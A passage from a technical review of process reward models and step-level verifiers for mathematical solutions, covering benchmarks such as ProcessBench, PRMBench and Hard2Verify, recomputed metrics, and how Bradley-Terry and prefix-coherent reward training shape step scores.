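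Reference answers can also bias a checker. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label steps for training. When given the reference answer, the model tended to accept flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers and to reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. ProcessBench's human annotators apparently avoided the first mistake, at least on hard problems, because they found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers.

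### ProcessBench: scores then and now

The table gives average first-error scores over the four parts.

| Verifier | Year of the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2024 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, writing a critique | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, vote over eight critiques | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, writing a critique | 2024 | 87.9 |
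| ScalePRM, 14 billion parameters | 2025 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-4B | 2026 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 |

The verifiers in this table used very different amounts of computation. QwQ's 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight critiques. With one critique, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, its scores on the four parts average 49.1. The result for o1-mini comes from one long critique, and the older process reward models generate no text.

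Process reward models have improved a great deal since 2024, but o1-mini still has the highest score in the ProcessBench table that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in November 2026. The table includes no newer proprietary model, so it doesn't show how well today's strongest models check the benchmark's solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which has about five times as many parameters as GPRM-14B, scored higher a year earlier, so GPRM-14B isn't the best process reward model on record.

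GPRM also works with more information than an ordinary process reward model. To judge a step, it reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps, then writes an analysis that ends in a verdict. The later steps help it recognise a detour that the solution goes on to justify or correct. In the researchers' comparison, adding them reduced the share of cases in which the model misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Using the later steps is fair when the task is to check a finished solution. But the 75.8 doesn't measure how well GPRM can judge a step as soon as a solver has written it, because the solver would have to finish the solution before GPRM could judge the step this way.

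The source of the training labels still affects the score. *ScalePRM*'s 67.5 comes from training on labels that a model produced without reference answers, by checking each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. With reference answers and no vote, the score was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of the steps, and labels from a single check agreed on 76%. Agreement is a form of accuracy, so both figures would be easier to interpret alongside the share of steps that are valid. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, reports its best overall result for a model trained on large-scale step supervision and a very low one for a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

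Readers can check a row of a ProcessBench table by recomputing its score, which is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. This sometimes exposes a copying mistake. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH part, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list accuracies of 43.3% on solutions with errors and 83.2% on flawless ones, and a score of 59.4. Those accuracies would give 57.0. The original table by Zheng and colleagues has 94.6% for flawless solutions, which does give 59.4.

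### VisualProcessBench: a lenient verifier or a guessing one?

VisualProcessBench tests whether a model can find every wrong step in a solution, because models increasingly correct themselves and later steps can be sound after an early mistake. Its 26,950 steps comprise 16,585 valid, 7,691 invalid and 2,674 neutral ones, and the neutral steps don't count towards the score. Thirteen annotators labelled the steps in three days, which works out at about 690 steps each per day, or one every 40 seconds in an eight-hour day. Wang and colleagues reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent back batches with mistakes.

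One of the weaker models they tested, InternVL2.5-8B, has an F1 of 76.8 on valid steps and 19.2 on invalid ones, with a macro F1 of 48.0. The researchers conclude that it rarely calls a step incorrect. The two scores reveal more than that. Together with the prevalence, they determine how many verdicts of each kind the model gave, by the method described for per-class F1. (The counts are approximate if the published scores average over the benchmark's five sources of problems.)

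| | Flagged | Accepted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps | about 1,040 | about 6,650 | 13.5% |
| Valid steps | about 2,100 | about 14,490 | 12.7% |

The model flags valid and invalid steps at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts contain almost no information about which steps are wrong. Telling it to be stricter would probably increase false alarms in the same proportion as correct detections.

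The published table gives "random guessing" a macro F1 of 50.0, but at this prevalence of invalid steps, a coin flip for each step would score about 48 and accepting every step about 41. Random guessing scores exactly 50 if it flags the same share of steps as are invalid. The invalid-class F1 then equals the prevalence p and the valid-class F1 equals 1 − p, so their average is always 1/2. A verifier that cannot distinguish valid from invalid steps should therefore be expected to score a little below 50.

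The best results on the benchmark are also far from perfect. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 62.3, the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter VisualPRM scored 62.0, and GPT-4o scored 60.3. All three date from early 2025 or earlier.

### PRMBench: rebuilding a score

Song and colleagues started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each to include one of eight types of error, among them contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. A ninth category consists of 165 correct alternative solutions. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

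PRMBench uses the label "wrong" broadly. Two of its nine categories, with 1,516 items between them, test for redundant steps and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be true. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged only 3.5% of the steps labelled wrong in the redundancy category. This lowers its PRMBench score, but wouldn't bother a user who wants a verifier to find errors.

The score is the average of the two per-class F1 scores, and a reader can rebuild it from the accuracies that the paper also gives. (The calculation here is not from the paper.) ReasonEval-7B accepts 95.5% of valid steps and flags 21.2% of invalid ones. In an average solution, with 11.3 valid and 2.1 invalid steps, this gives

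- hits: 2.1 × 0.212 = 0.45
- misses: 2.1 − 0.45 = 1.65
- false alarms: 11.3 × 0.045 = 0.51
- true negatives: 11.3 − 0.51 = 10.79

The invalid-class F1 is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.51 + 1.65) = 0.29, and the valid-class F1 is 21.58 ÷ (21.58 + 0.51 + 1.65) = 0.91. Their mean is 0.60, as published. The same calculation gives the following results for other verifiers:

| Verifier | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps flagged | Rebuilt score | Published score |
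|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60 | 60.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, detailed results | 88.5% | 42.7% | 65 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, table on bias | 30.1% | 79.7% | 37 | 36.2 |
| Accepts every step | 100% | 0% | 46 | – |
| Coin flip, listed as "Random" | 50% | 50% | 43 | 50.0 |

The published baseline of 50.0 for random verdicts is mistakenly the average of the two accuracies instead of the two F1 scores, which is 43. Song and colleagues use this baseline to say that some models do worse than random guessing. Math-Shepherd scores 47.0, which is below the published baseline but above the correct one. It flags 61.1% of invalid steps and 48.5% of valid ones, so its verdicts are somewhat informative. MetaMath-13B, a general mathematics model, has a higher macro F1 of 49.4, even though it flags 6.3% of invalid steps and 5.6% of valid ones, which is hardly better than chance.

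The paper reports two scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 and 36.2. Each fits the accuracies printed with it, so neither is a simple misprint, and the model must have given two different sets of verdicts. Most likely, the researchers changed its threshold and updated only some of the tables. Both pairs of accuracies could lie on one ROC curve, with a lenient threshold that flags 11.5% of valid steps and a harsh one that flags 69.9%. Some of the results for single error types also match the harsh version. On false statements, for example, Skywork-PRM-7B scores 69.4 in the main table and 36.7 in the detailed one. It is better to cite 65.1, since the main results and the detailed results for the whole benchmark agree on it. If this explanation is right, the choice of threshold alone changed the score by 29 points.

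In the original tests, Gemini-2.0-thinking and o1-mini tied for the top model score, 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the items. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on a sample of 450. By November 2026, GPRM-14B had reached 74.6.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserting errors is cheap because the designer knows roughly where each error is and doesn't need experts to find it. It also lets the designer test one type of error at a time. However, Pandit and colleagues point out that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make when they try to solve a problem.

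An example that Song and colleagues present as representative shows what can go wrong. The task is to compute

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The first six steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), and step 7 says that only the sines remain. GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem needs a product. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the first false calculation is in step 12. Step 9 correctly states that sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and step 14 correctly says that the detour doesn't help. The last step, which the benchmark labels correct, says that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". A model trying to solve the problem would be unlikely to write this about an error it hadn't noticed.

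ReasonEval-7B scored steps 8 to 11 between 67 and 79 out of 100, step 12 at 49, and step 13 at 35. By the benchmark's labels, it missed four errors before it found one. A mathematician might say that it accepted an unhelpful plan and three true statements, then caught the first false calculation. However, it also gave step 4, which is valid, a score of only 21.

One example can't show how common such labels are. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. At that rate, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items could have a faulty change. The volunteers judged each rewritten solution as a whole, so they may have missed individual steps with the wrong label.

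Inserted errors also tend to come later than natural ones. The first error in PRMBench is at about step 8 on average, while many of the natural errors in ProcessBench occur within the first few steps. PRMBench also takes its correct original solutions from PRM800K, which several of the tested models were trained on. These models may have seen the original solutions in training, which could make the altered passages easier to spot.

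Training on inserted errors might also help more on PRMBench than elsewhere. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues inserted errors into the solutions they used for the first stage of GPRM's training. GPRM-4B beats the earlier GenPRM-7B by 73.9 to 67.4 on PRMBench, but both score 74.3 on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. For a user who wants to find the mistakes models actually make, a result on natural errors should carry more weight.

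### Hard2Verify: recent problems and strong solvers

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions held in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. In 78.5% of the samples, the problem is open-ended, so a verifier can't rely on a known final answer. Annotation, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, compared with 40 seconds for VisualProcessBench. Even these frontier models made many mistakes, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no invalid step.

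The benchmark's three tasks are to judge every step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and locate the first error. For each task, the researchers report what they call "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect cases. On single steps, this score differs from both the invalid-class F1 and the macro F1.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
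|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open weights) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |

The paper also gives balanced accuracy, the plain average of the same two accuracies. If M is the plain average and H the harmonic mean, the two accuracies are

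M ± √(M² − M × H).

For GPT-4.1's verdicts on steps, M is 0.562 and H is 0.247, so the two accuracies are 98% and 14%. The researchers' charts show that weak verifiers err by accepting too many steps, so 98% is the accuracy on valid steps and 14% the accuracy on invalid ones. GPT-4.1 therefore caught only about 110 of the 780 invalid steps. Its macro F1 would be about 50, twice its Balanced F1. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 94% and 79%, so GPT-5, the best verifier in the study, still accepted about 165 invalid steps.

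Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, although the task in both was to find the first error. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger solvers that make subtler mistakes, and a labelling rule that is stricter about justification. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the lower score.

Pandit and colleagues describe such results as well below random guessing, which they assume scores 50. That baseline is right for verdicts on single steps, where a coin flip has an accuracy of 50% on both classes, but wrong for locating the first error. The solutions have 9.3 steps on average, so someone who picks at random from "no error" and the individual steps is right about one time in ten. A score of 37.3 is poor but far above that. On single steps, Skywork-PRM-7B is worse than chance. Its balanced accuracy of 38.5 means it flags a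 larger share of the valid steps than of the invalid ones.

How a model was run could matter as much as which model it was. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a verdict on every step and taking the first one it rejected raised its first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. More reasoning per critique raised gpt-oss-120B's score on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6, but majority votes over up to 16 short critiques barely changed the result for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

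One of the paper's more hopeful findings, that verifying seems easier than solving, is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared the share of steps a model solved correctly with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solutions, and the second was almost always higher. But a model that accepted all its own steps would get the same score on both, so to score higher at judging, it only has to flag as wrong more incorrect steps than correct ones.

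Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. Zhou and colleagues use it alongside ProcessBench to test how well verifiers locate the first error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 mini on it and reports precision and recall for steps and for whole proofs, with flawed proofs as the positive class. Reporting precision and recall shows the effect of false alarms, which Balanced F1 does not.

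### Newer tests on proofs

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests for this with VerifierBench, which first scores only whether the verdict is right. A second model then checks whether the verifier's explanation and the error location it gives match the experts' notes. On average, the stricter test lowered accuracy on invalid proofs by 12.3 points and the harmonic mean of the accuracies on valid and invalid proofs by 9.0. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on the stricter test. Tests that score only a yes-or-no verdict, including those on single steps, may overstate how well a verifier understands the errors it finds.

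*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) evaluates proofs in research mathematics. Its verifier treats every step as unproven until it can fill in the details, and rechecks each apparent error before rejecting the step, to avoid pedantic false alarms. The paper finds that language models easily mistake formal-sounding false proofs for valid ones in areas where their knowledge is weak.

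### Why accuracy on pairs is a different measure

Benchmarks for general reward models usually consist of preference pairs, as Wang and colleagues note. RewardBench, which has a mathematics subset, is a well-known example. The model scores both solutions in a pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better solution gets the higher score.

This accuracy does not measure whether a reward model judges individual steps correctly. In the cosine problem, a model could prefer the solution that ends in 152 because it identifies the right answer, without detecting the false identity in the other solution, and still receive full credit.

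Pairwise comparison also doesn't test whether a single threshold separates correct solutions from flawed ones. A model can rank every pair correctly without such a threshold, because its scores can be offset from one problem to the next.

Every pair is also guaranteed to contain exactly one better solution. A step verifier has no such guarantee. Most of the steps it checks are valid and many solutions contain no error, but a test on pairs can't measure how often it flags an error in a correct solution. Pairs of steps that follow the same prefix would be closer to the task, since they would at least test whether the model can tell a good step from a bad one in context. But the better step may still be invalid, and the worse one may be true but unhelpful.

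## Reward models trained on pairs of whole solutions

A developer can build preference pairs for mathematics by sampling several solutions to each problem, comparing their final answers with a reference answer and pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for 356,000 problems with six solutions each. They dropped every problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, since it would yield no pairs.

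### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each solution has a score r, and the probability that solution A beats solution B is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The probability of all the preferences together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns it into a sum to minimise, in which each pair contributes

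loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Suppose the cosine solution that ends in 152 scores 3 and the one that ends in 28 scores 1. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability of the correct preference is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 2.13 if they were swapped.

The strength of the correction for each pair is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 for a gap of 2, 0.5 for a gap of 0 and 0.88 for a gap of −2. The formula therefore gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the correction as largest for pairs with similar scores.

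When the labels come from checked answers, the correct solution in each pair is always the preferred one, and the loss keeps falling as its score rises further above the incorrect solution's. Increasing the gap between the scores from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The scale of the scores therefore depends partly on how long the developer trains the model.

### A free constant for every problem

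The formula shows why preference training leaves a free constant for each problem. If both scores in a pair rise by c, the loss stays the same, because

(r(better) + c) − (r(worse) + c) = r(better) − r(worse).

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. They also prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal model in the main use of reward models, which is training a language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from its original version. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N selection either.

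Verification requires a threshold, so there the constant matters. The following invented scores come from two reward models with exactly the same loss.

| Solution | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine problem, correct | 1 | 3 |
| Cosine problem, incorrect | −1 | 1 |
| Face-mask problem, correct | 1 | −1 |
| Face-mask problem, incorrect | −1 | −3 |

With a threshold of 0, model P classifies all four solutions correctly, while model Q accepts both cosine solutions and rejects both face-mask solutions. No other threshold would classify all four correctly for Q, because it would have to accept a score of −1 and reject a score of 1. P and Q fit the training data equally well, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning across problems.

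A real network uses the same weights for every problem, which may keep the offsets smaller than in this example, but the loss does nothing to limit them. Developers have several ways to give zero a meaning:

- **Centring the scores.** Rafailov and colleagues mention an older practice of shifting the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt. Zero then marks the average sampled solution, not the boundary between right and wrong. If every solution sampled for a hard problem is wrong, some will still score above zero unless they all tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a simpler version, which subtracts a running mean. A single mean for all problems leaves the offsets between them in place.
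- **Comparing solutions to different problems.** If a correct solution to one problem has to beat an incorrect solution to another, changing the offset of only one problem changes the loss. With enough such pairs, only one overall constant remains free, and a few labelled solutions could fix it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts improved reward models considerably, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar.
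- **Training a classifier.** A loss that labels each solution correct or incorrect on its own does fix the zero. But it did slightly worse in *AceMath*'s tests of choosing the best of eight solutions. The average for the 72-billion-parameter model was 68.66% with this loss and 69.53% with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss.

The *AceMath* comparison helps explain why developers accept scores that have no meaningful zero. A team that judges its reward model by best-of-N will prefer the Bradley-Terry loss, even though its advantage is under one point.

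### Scores before the last token

These remedies all concern complete solutions, but a reward model can also produce a score after every token, because the layer that converts the last internal state into a score can be applied to any other. In the language models that developers usually adapt, the state at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. The score at the end of step 2 is therefore a score for the text up to that point.

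The loss contains only the scores at the last tokens of the two solutions. If r₁, …, r_K are the scores after each of the K tokens of a solution, the derivative of the loss is non-zero with respect to r_K and zero with respect to every earlier score. Training still changes the earlier scores, because all positions share the same weights, but the loss gives them no target.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026), Alex Nikulkov of Meta trained reward models on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each test pair, he checked whether the reward model scored the preferred response higher, first with both responses complete and then with only the first half of each.

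The standard Llama model chose correctly for 92.6% of complete pairs and 51.1% of half-finished ones, where chance is 50%. On the half-finished pairs, four of the six Qwen3 models scored between 48.0% and 52.3%, and the two largest both scored 60.1%. With roughly 8,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the two largest models can judge unfinished responses somewhat better than chance. Standard models also scored between 48.9% and 53.8% in another experiment, which tested every combination of three training sets and three test sets.

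The test uses general preference data without step labels. It measures whether half a response predicts which complete response is better, not whether any step is valid. Still, a score that doesn't separate promising halves from poor ones is unlikely to identify a single wrong line.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports much better partial scores. For one standard reward model and 50 chat prompts, the scores of partial responses correlated with the final scores at 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Offsets between prompts could account for part of that correlation, just as they can inflate a pooled AUC. Nikulkov's test compares responses to the same prompt, so these offsets cancel.

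*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds a language model's internal states at the end of each step into a small network with about 2 million parameters. The network matched or beat a much larger text-based verifier in 15 of 16 settings. But it learns from outcome labels and ranks whole solutions, so these results don't show whether it can judge individual steps.

Even a loss that includes every prefix can leave the scores for early prefixes meaningless. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained a model to estimate the probability that each prefix contains an error, and used the highest estimate as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon gave meaningful estimates only for the last prefix, which contains the entire solution and is therefore enough to predict the label.

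### Training each prefix to predict the final reward

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each solution in a pair:

- lookahead term = sum of (r_k − r_K)² over all tokens k before the last
- smoothness term = sum of (r_(k−1) − r_k)² over all neighbouring tokens

The lookahead term pulls every earlier score towards the final one, and the smoothness term pulls every score towards the next. In both cases, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its final scores less accurate. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1.

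The lookahead term makes each score an average over possible endings. Suppose the same prefix has four continuations, with final rewards of 4, 4, 2 and −2. A single score f has to serve for all four. Its average squared error is 6 if f = 2, which is the mean, and 7 if f = 3. In general, for a final reward Z,

average of (Z − f)² = variance of Z + (mean of Z − f)².

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the best f is the mean of Z among solutions that begin with this prefix. This is the conditional expectation of the final reward.

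The smoothness term leads to the same result, as we can see by working backwards from the final score. The best score at the second-to-last token is the expected final score. The best score one token earlier is the expected value of that expectation, which is again the expected final score, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier token. This result requires holding the later score fixed. If training could adjust both scores, the best score would be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

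The trained scores therefore estimate the prefix value on the reward model's scale, not as a probability. Both terms have the same form as standard losses for training value functions in reinforcement learning, which explains the paper's title. The prefix value is an expectation over continuations like those in the training data, so the same prefix could have a different value for another solver.

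| Base model | Complete responses: standard | Complete responses: with added terms | Halves: standard | Halves: with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
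| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The improvement shows that half a response usually contains enough information to rank it correctly. Both columns use the same halves, and the new Llama model ranks 84.7% of them correctly. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed, but only because the weights are small. With a lookahead weight of 1 and no smoothness term, it fell to 72.8% for Llama.

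The scores are only approximately conditional expectations. If they were exact, the remaining error (final score minus current score) would be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, meaning that when a partial response scores high, the final score tends to be even higher. This suggests that the scores of partial responses are too moderate.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains the scores of partial and complete responses to agree, but applies a modified Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of partial responses. A second reward model, trained on complete responses, supplies a confidence for each partial pair. Confidence tends to be higher for longer partial responses, which are easier to judge.

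### The change in score as a step score

The two added terms don't remove the free constant. They contain only differences between scores for the same solution, so adding c to all scores for one problem leaves them unchanged. A prefix score is therefore still unsuitable for a threshold across problems. But subtracting consecutive prefix scores cancels the constant:

step score = score at the end of the step − score at the end of the previous step.

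The next table applies this to the cosine solution, using invented prefix scores and a score of 1.0 before step 0. The last two columns show the differences when σ converts each prefix score to a number between 0 and 1 before the subtraction. The first of them uses the original scores, and the second uses the same scores with 4 added to each.

| Step | Prefix score | Difference | Difference after σ | Difference after σ, with 4 added |
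|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.04 | +0.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.3 | +0.05 | +0.00 |
| 2 (false identity) | −1.0 | −2.5 | −0.55 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.00 |
| 4 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

With a threshold of −1, the plain difference flags only step 2, and adding 4 to every score wouldn't change that. The version with σ does depend on the added constant. A threshold of −0.3 flags step 2 with the original scores but flags nothing after the shift. The plain difference still has no natural scale, because training can stretch all the gaps between scores, so a threshold of −1 that suits one model may not suit another.

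The first step needs a starting value. In his ProcessBench tests, Nikulkov used the score at the first token of that step. Elsewhere, the paper sets the reward of an empty response to 0 so that the changes add up to the final score. This is convenient for explaining a total, but it would add the whole constant to the first step's score.

### Results on ProcessBench

For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematical solutions with labels for final answers only. He considered the plain difference between consecutive scores, their difference after σ and their ratio after σ. For each model tested this way, he chose the method and threshold with the highest first-error score on the GSM8K part and used them on all four parts.

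| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent reward model, mathematical data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Coherent reward model, general preference data | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (step labels) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step labels) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

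The average of 44.9 is the best among the models in the paper trained only on outcomes, slightly ahead of a log-ratio reward at 43.2. It includes the GSM8K part used for tuning, and the other three parts average only 36.9. Model size doesn't explain most of the gap to the 72B model, because the step-labelled 7B model scores 73.5. The training data also matter a great deal, since the same method scores only 23.7 with general preference data, even though that training produced good predictions from half-finished responses.

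How a developer extracts step scores from a network also matters. Another method, ABC, divides the final reward among the tokens according to how strongly the network's attention links each token to the last token. It scored 24.7 when applied to Nikulkov's mathematical reward model.

Other work suggests that labels on whole solutions can support much better step checking. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* replaces the highest error estimate with a weighted average that favours high estimates but gives every prefix some weight. With final-answer labels, its 7B model averaged 40.2. A separate experiment used PRM800K's human step labels to determine whether each solution contained an error, then trained a model on only that one label per solution. The result was close to that of a model trained on every step label. A correct final answer is a noisy substitute for a correct solution, and this noise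 may account for part of the gap.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results with a verifier that writes out its reasoning. It produces an analysis, a label for every step and a verdict on the whole solution. During training it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. That is above the 72B model trained on step labels and GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4), but below o1-mini (87.9). Two methods that produce scores instead of text reached 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 labelled solutions and a closely related base model.

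Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with an argument from information theory. If the verifier can't judge a solution at a glance, and if the validity of the steps largely determines the outcome, then an analysis that leads to correct verdicts must contain information about the steps. The argument is weaker for problems where flawed solutions often reach the right answer. The base model could already check many steps before this training, as its score of 60.3 shows, so the outcome labels improved an existing skill.

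### An earlier attempt with goal states

In 2024, Nath and colleagues tried to make intermediate positions informative by training the network's internal states directly. They built 257,584 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 12,518 problems and added a second loss to the Bradley-Terry loss. The second loss makes the internal states at two points in the correct solution more similar. It also makes the state at a point in the correct solution less similar to the state at a point in the incorrect one. The state at an early point should then resemble the later states of solutions that succeed.

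The researchers judged a partial solution by the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) between its current state and a "goal state", the average final state of all the correct solutions in the training data. The extra loss also improved the ordinary reward scores for complete solutions, raising the AUC by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH. AUC was generally higher on partial solutions too, but it measures how well the scores predict whether the final answer is correct, not whether individual steps are.

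The similarity to the goal state has a natural zero, which the researchers used as a threshold. They sampled 50 solutions per problem and discarded those whose similarity fell below zero at any token. On MATH, this removed 65.6% of the solutions and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 55.6% to 59.6%. The share of remaining solutions that were correct rose to 52.0%, from 40.2% before filtering. These figures imply that roughly a third of the discarded solutions had the right answer, and that the filter removed more than half of all correct solutions. Such a filter can improve a majority vote by raising the share of correct answers, but a similarity below zero is weak evidence of an error.

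In two published examples, the similarity drops where the solution makes its mistake. In one of them, the mistake is multiplying the price of a dozen doughnuts by 12. Two selected examples can't establish how often the similarity drops at a mistake.

### When a falling reward is not an error

Changes in expected reward reliably identify errors only if invalid steps lower the expected reward and valid steps don't. Either condition can fail, even if the reward model predicts perfectly. In the following invented cases, the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

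| Step | Valid? | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time | Yes | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| "There are 2 days in a day", in the face-mask problem | No | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°), from a solver that usually makes this mistake | No | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

In the first case, the solver adds the numbers in pairs (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) 80% of the time, and then succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise it adds them one at a time and succeeds only 40% of the time. Its chance of success at the start is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. Writing 1 + 2 = 3 is valid, but it shows that the solver is adding the numbers one at a time, so the chance of success falls to 0.40.

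Such falls in the score are unavoidable. If the score is exactly the expected final reward, its average change over all the steps the solver might write next is zero. So if some of those steps raise the score, others must lower it, even when all of them are valid.

The face-mask step fails in the opposite direction, because the false statement leads to the right answer and the expectation rises. In the cosine case, the expectation was already low because the solver was likely to use the false identity, so a perfect predictor's score falls only slightly when the solver makes the mistake. No threshold on the change in score handles all three cases, because any threshold that catches the false identity also flags the valid addition.

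Nikulkov acknowledges that the expected outcome isn't the same as the quality of a prefix, and some of his examples show the difference. In one, the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and the response continues after "Rome" with the true remark that the city is also known as The Eternal City. The score falls and then partly recovers, although the response contains no factual error, because the reward model gives short answers higher scores. In another, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The drop marks the error here, but the recovery isn't evidence that the response has corrected it.

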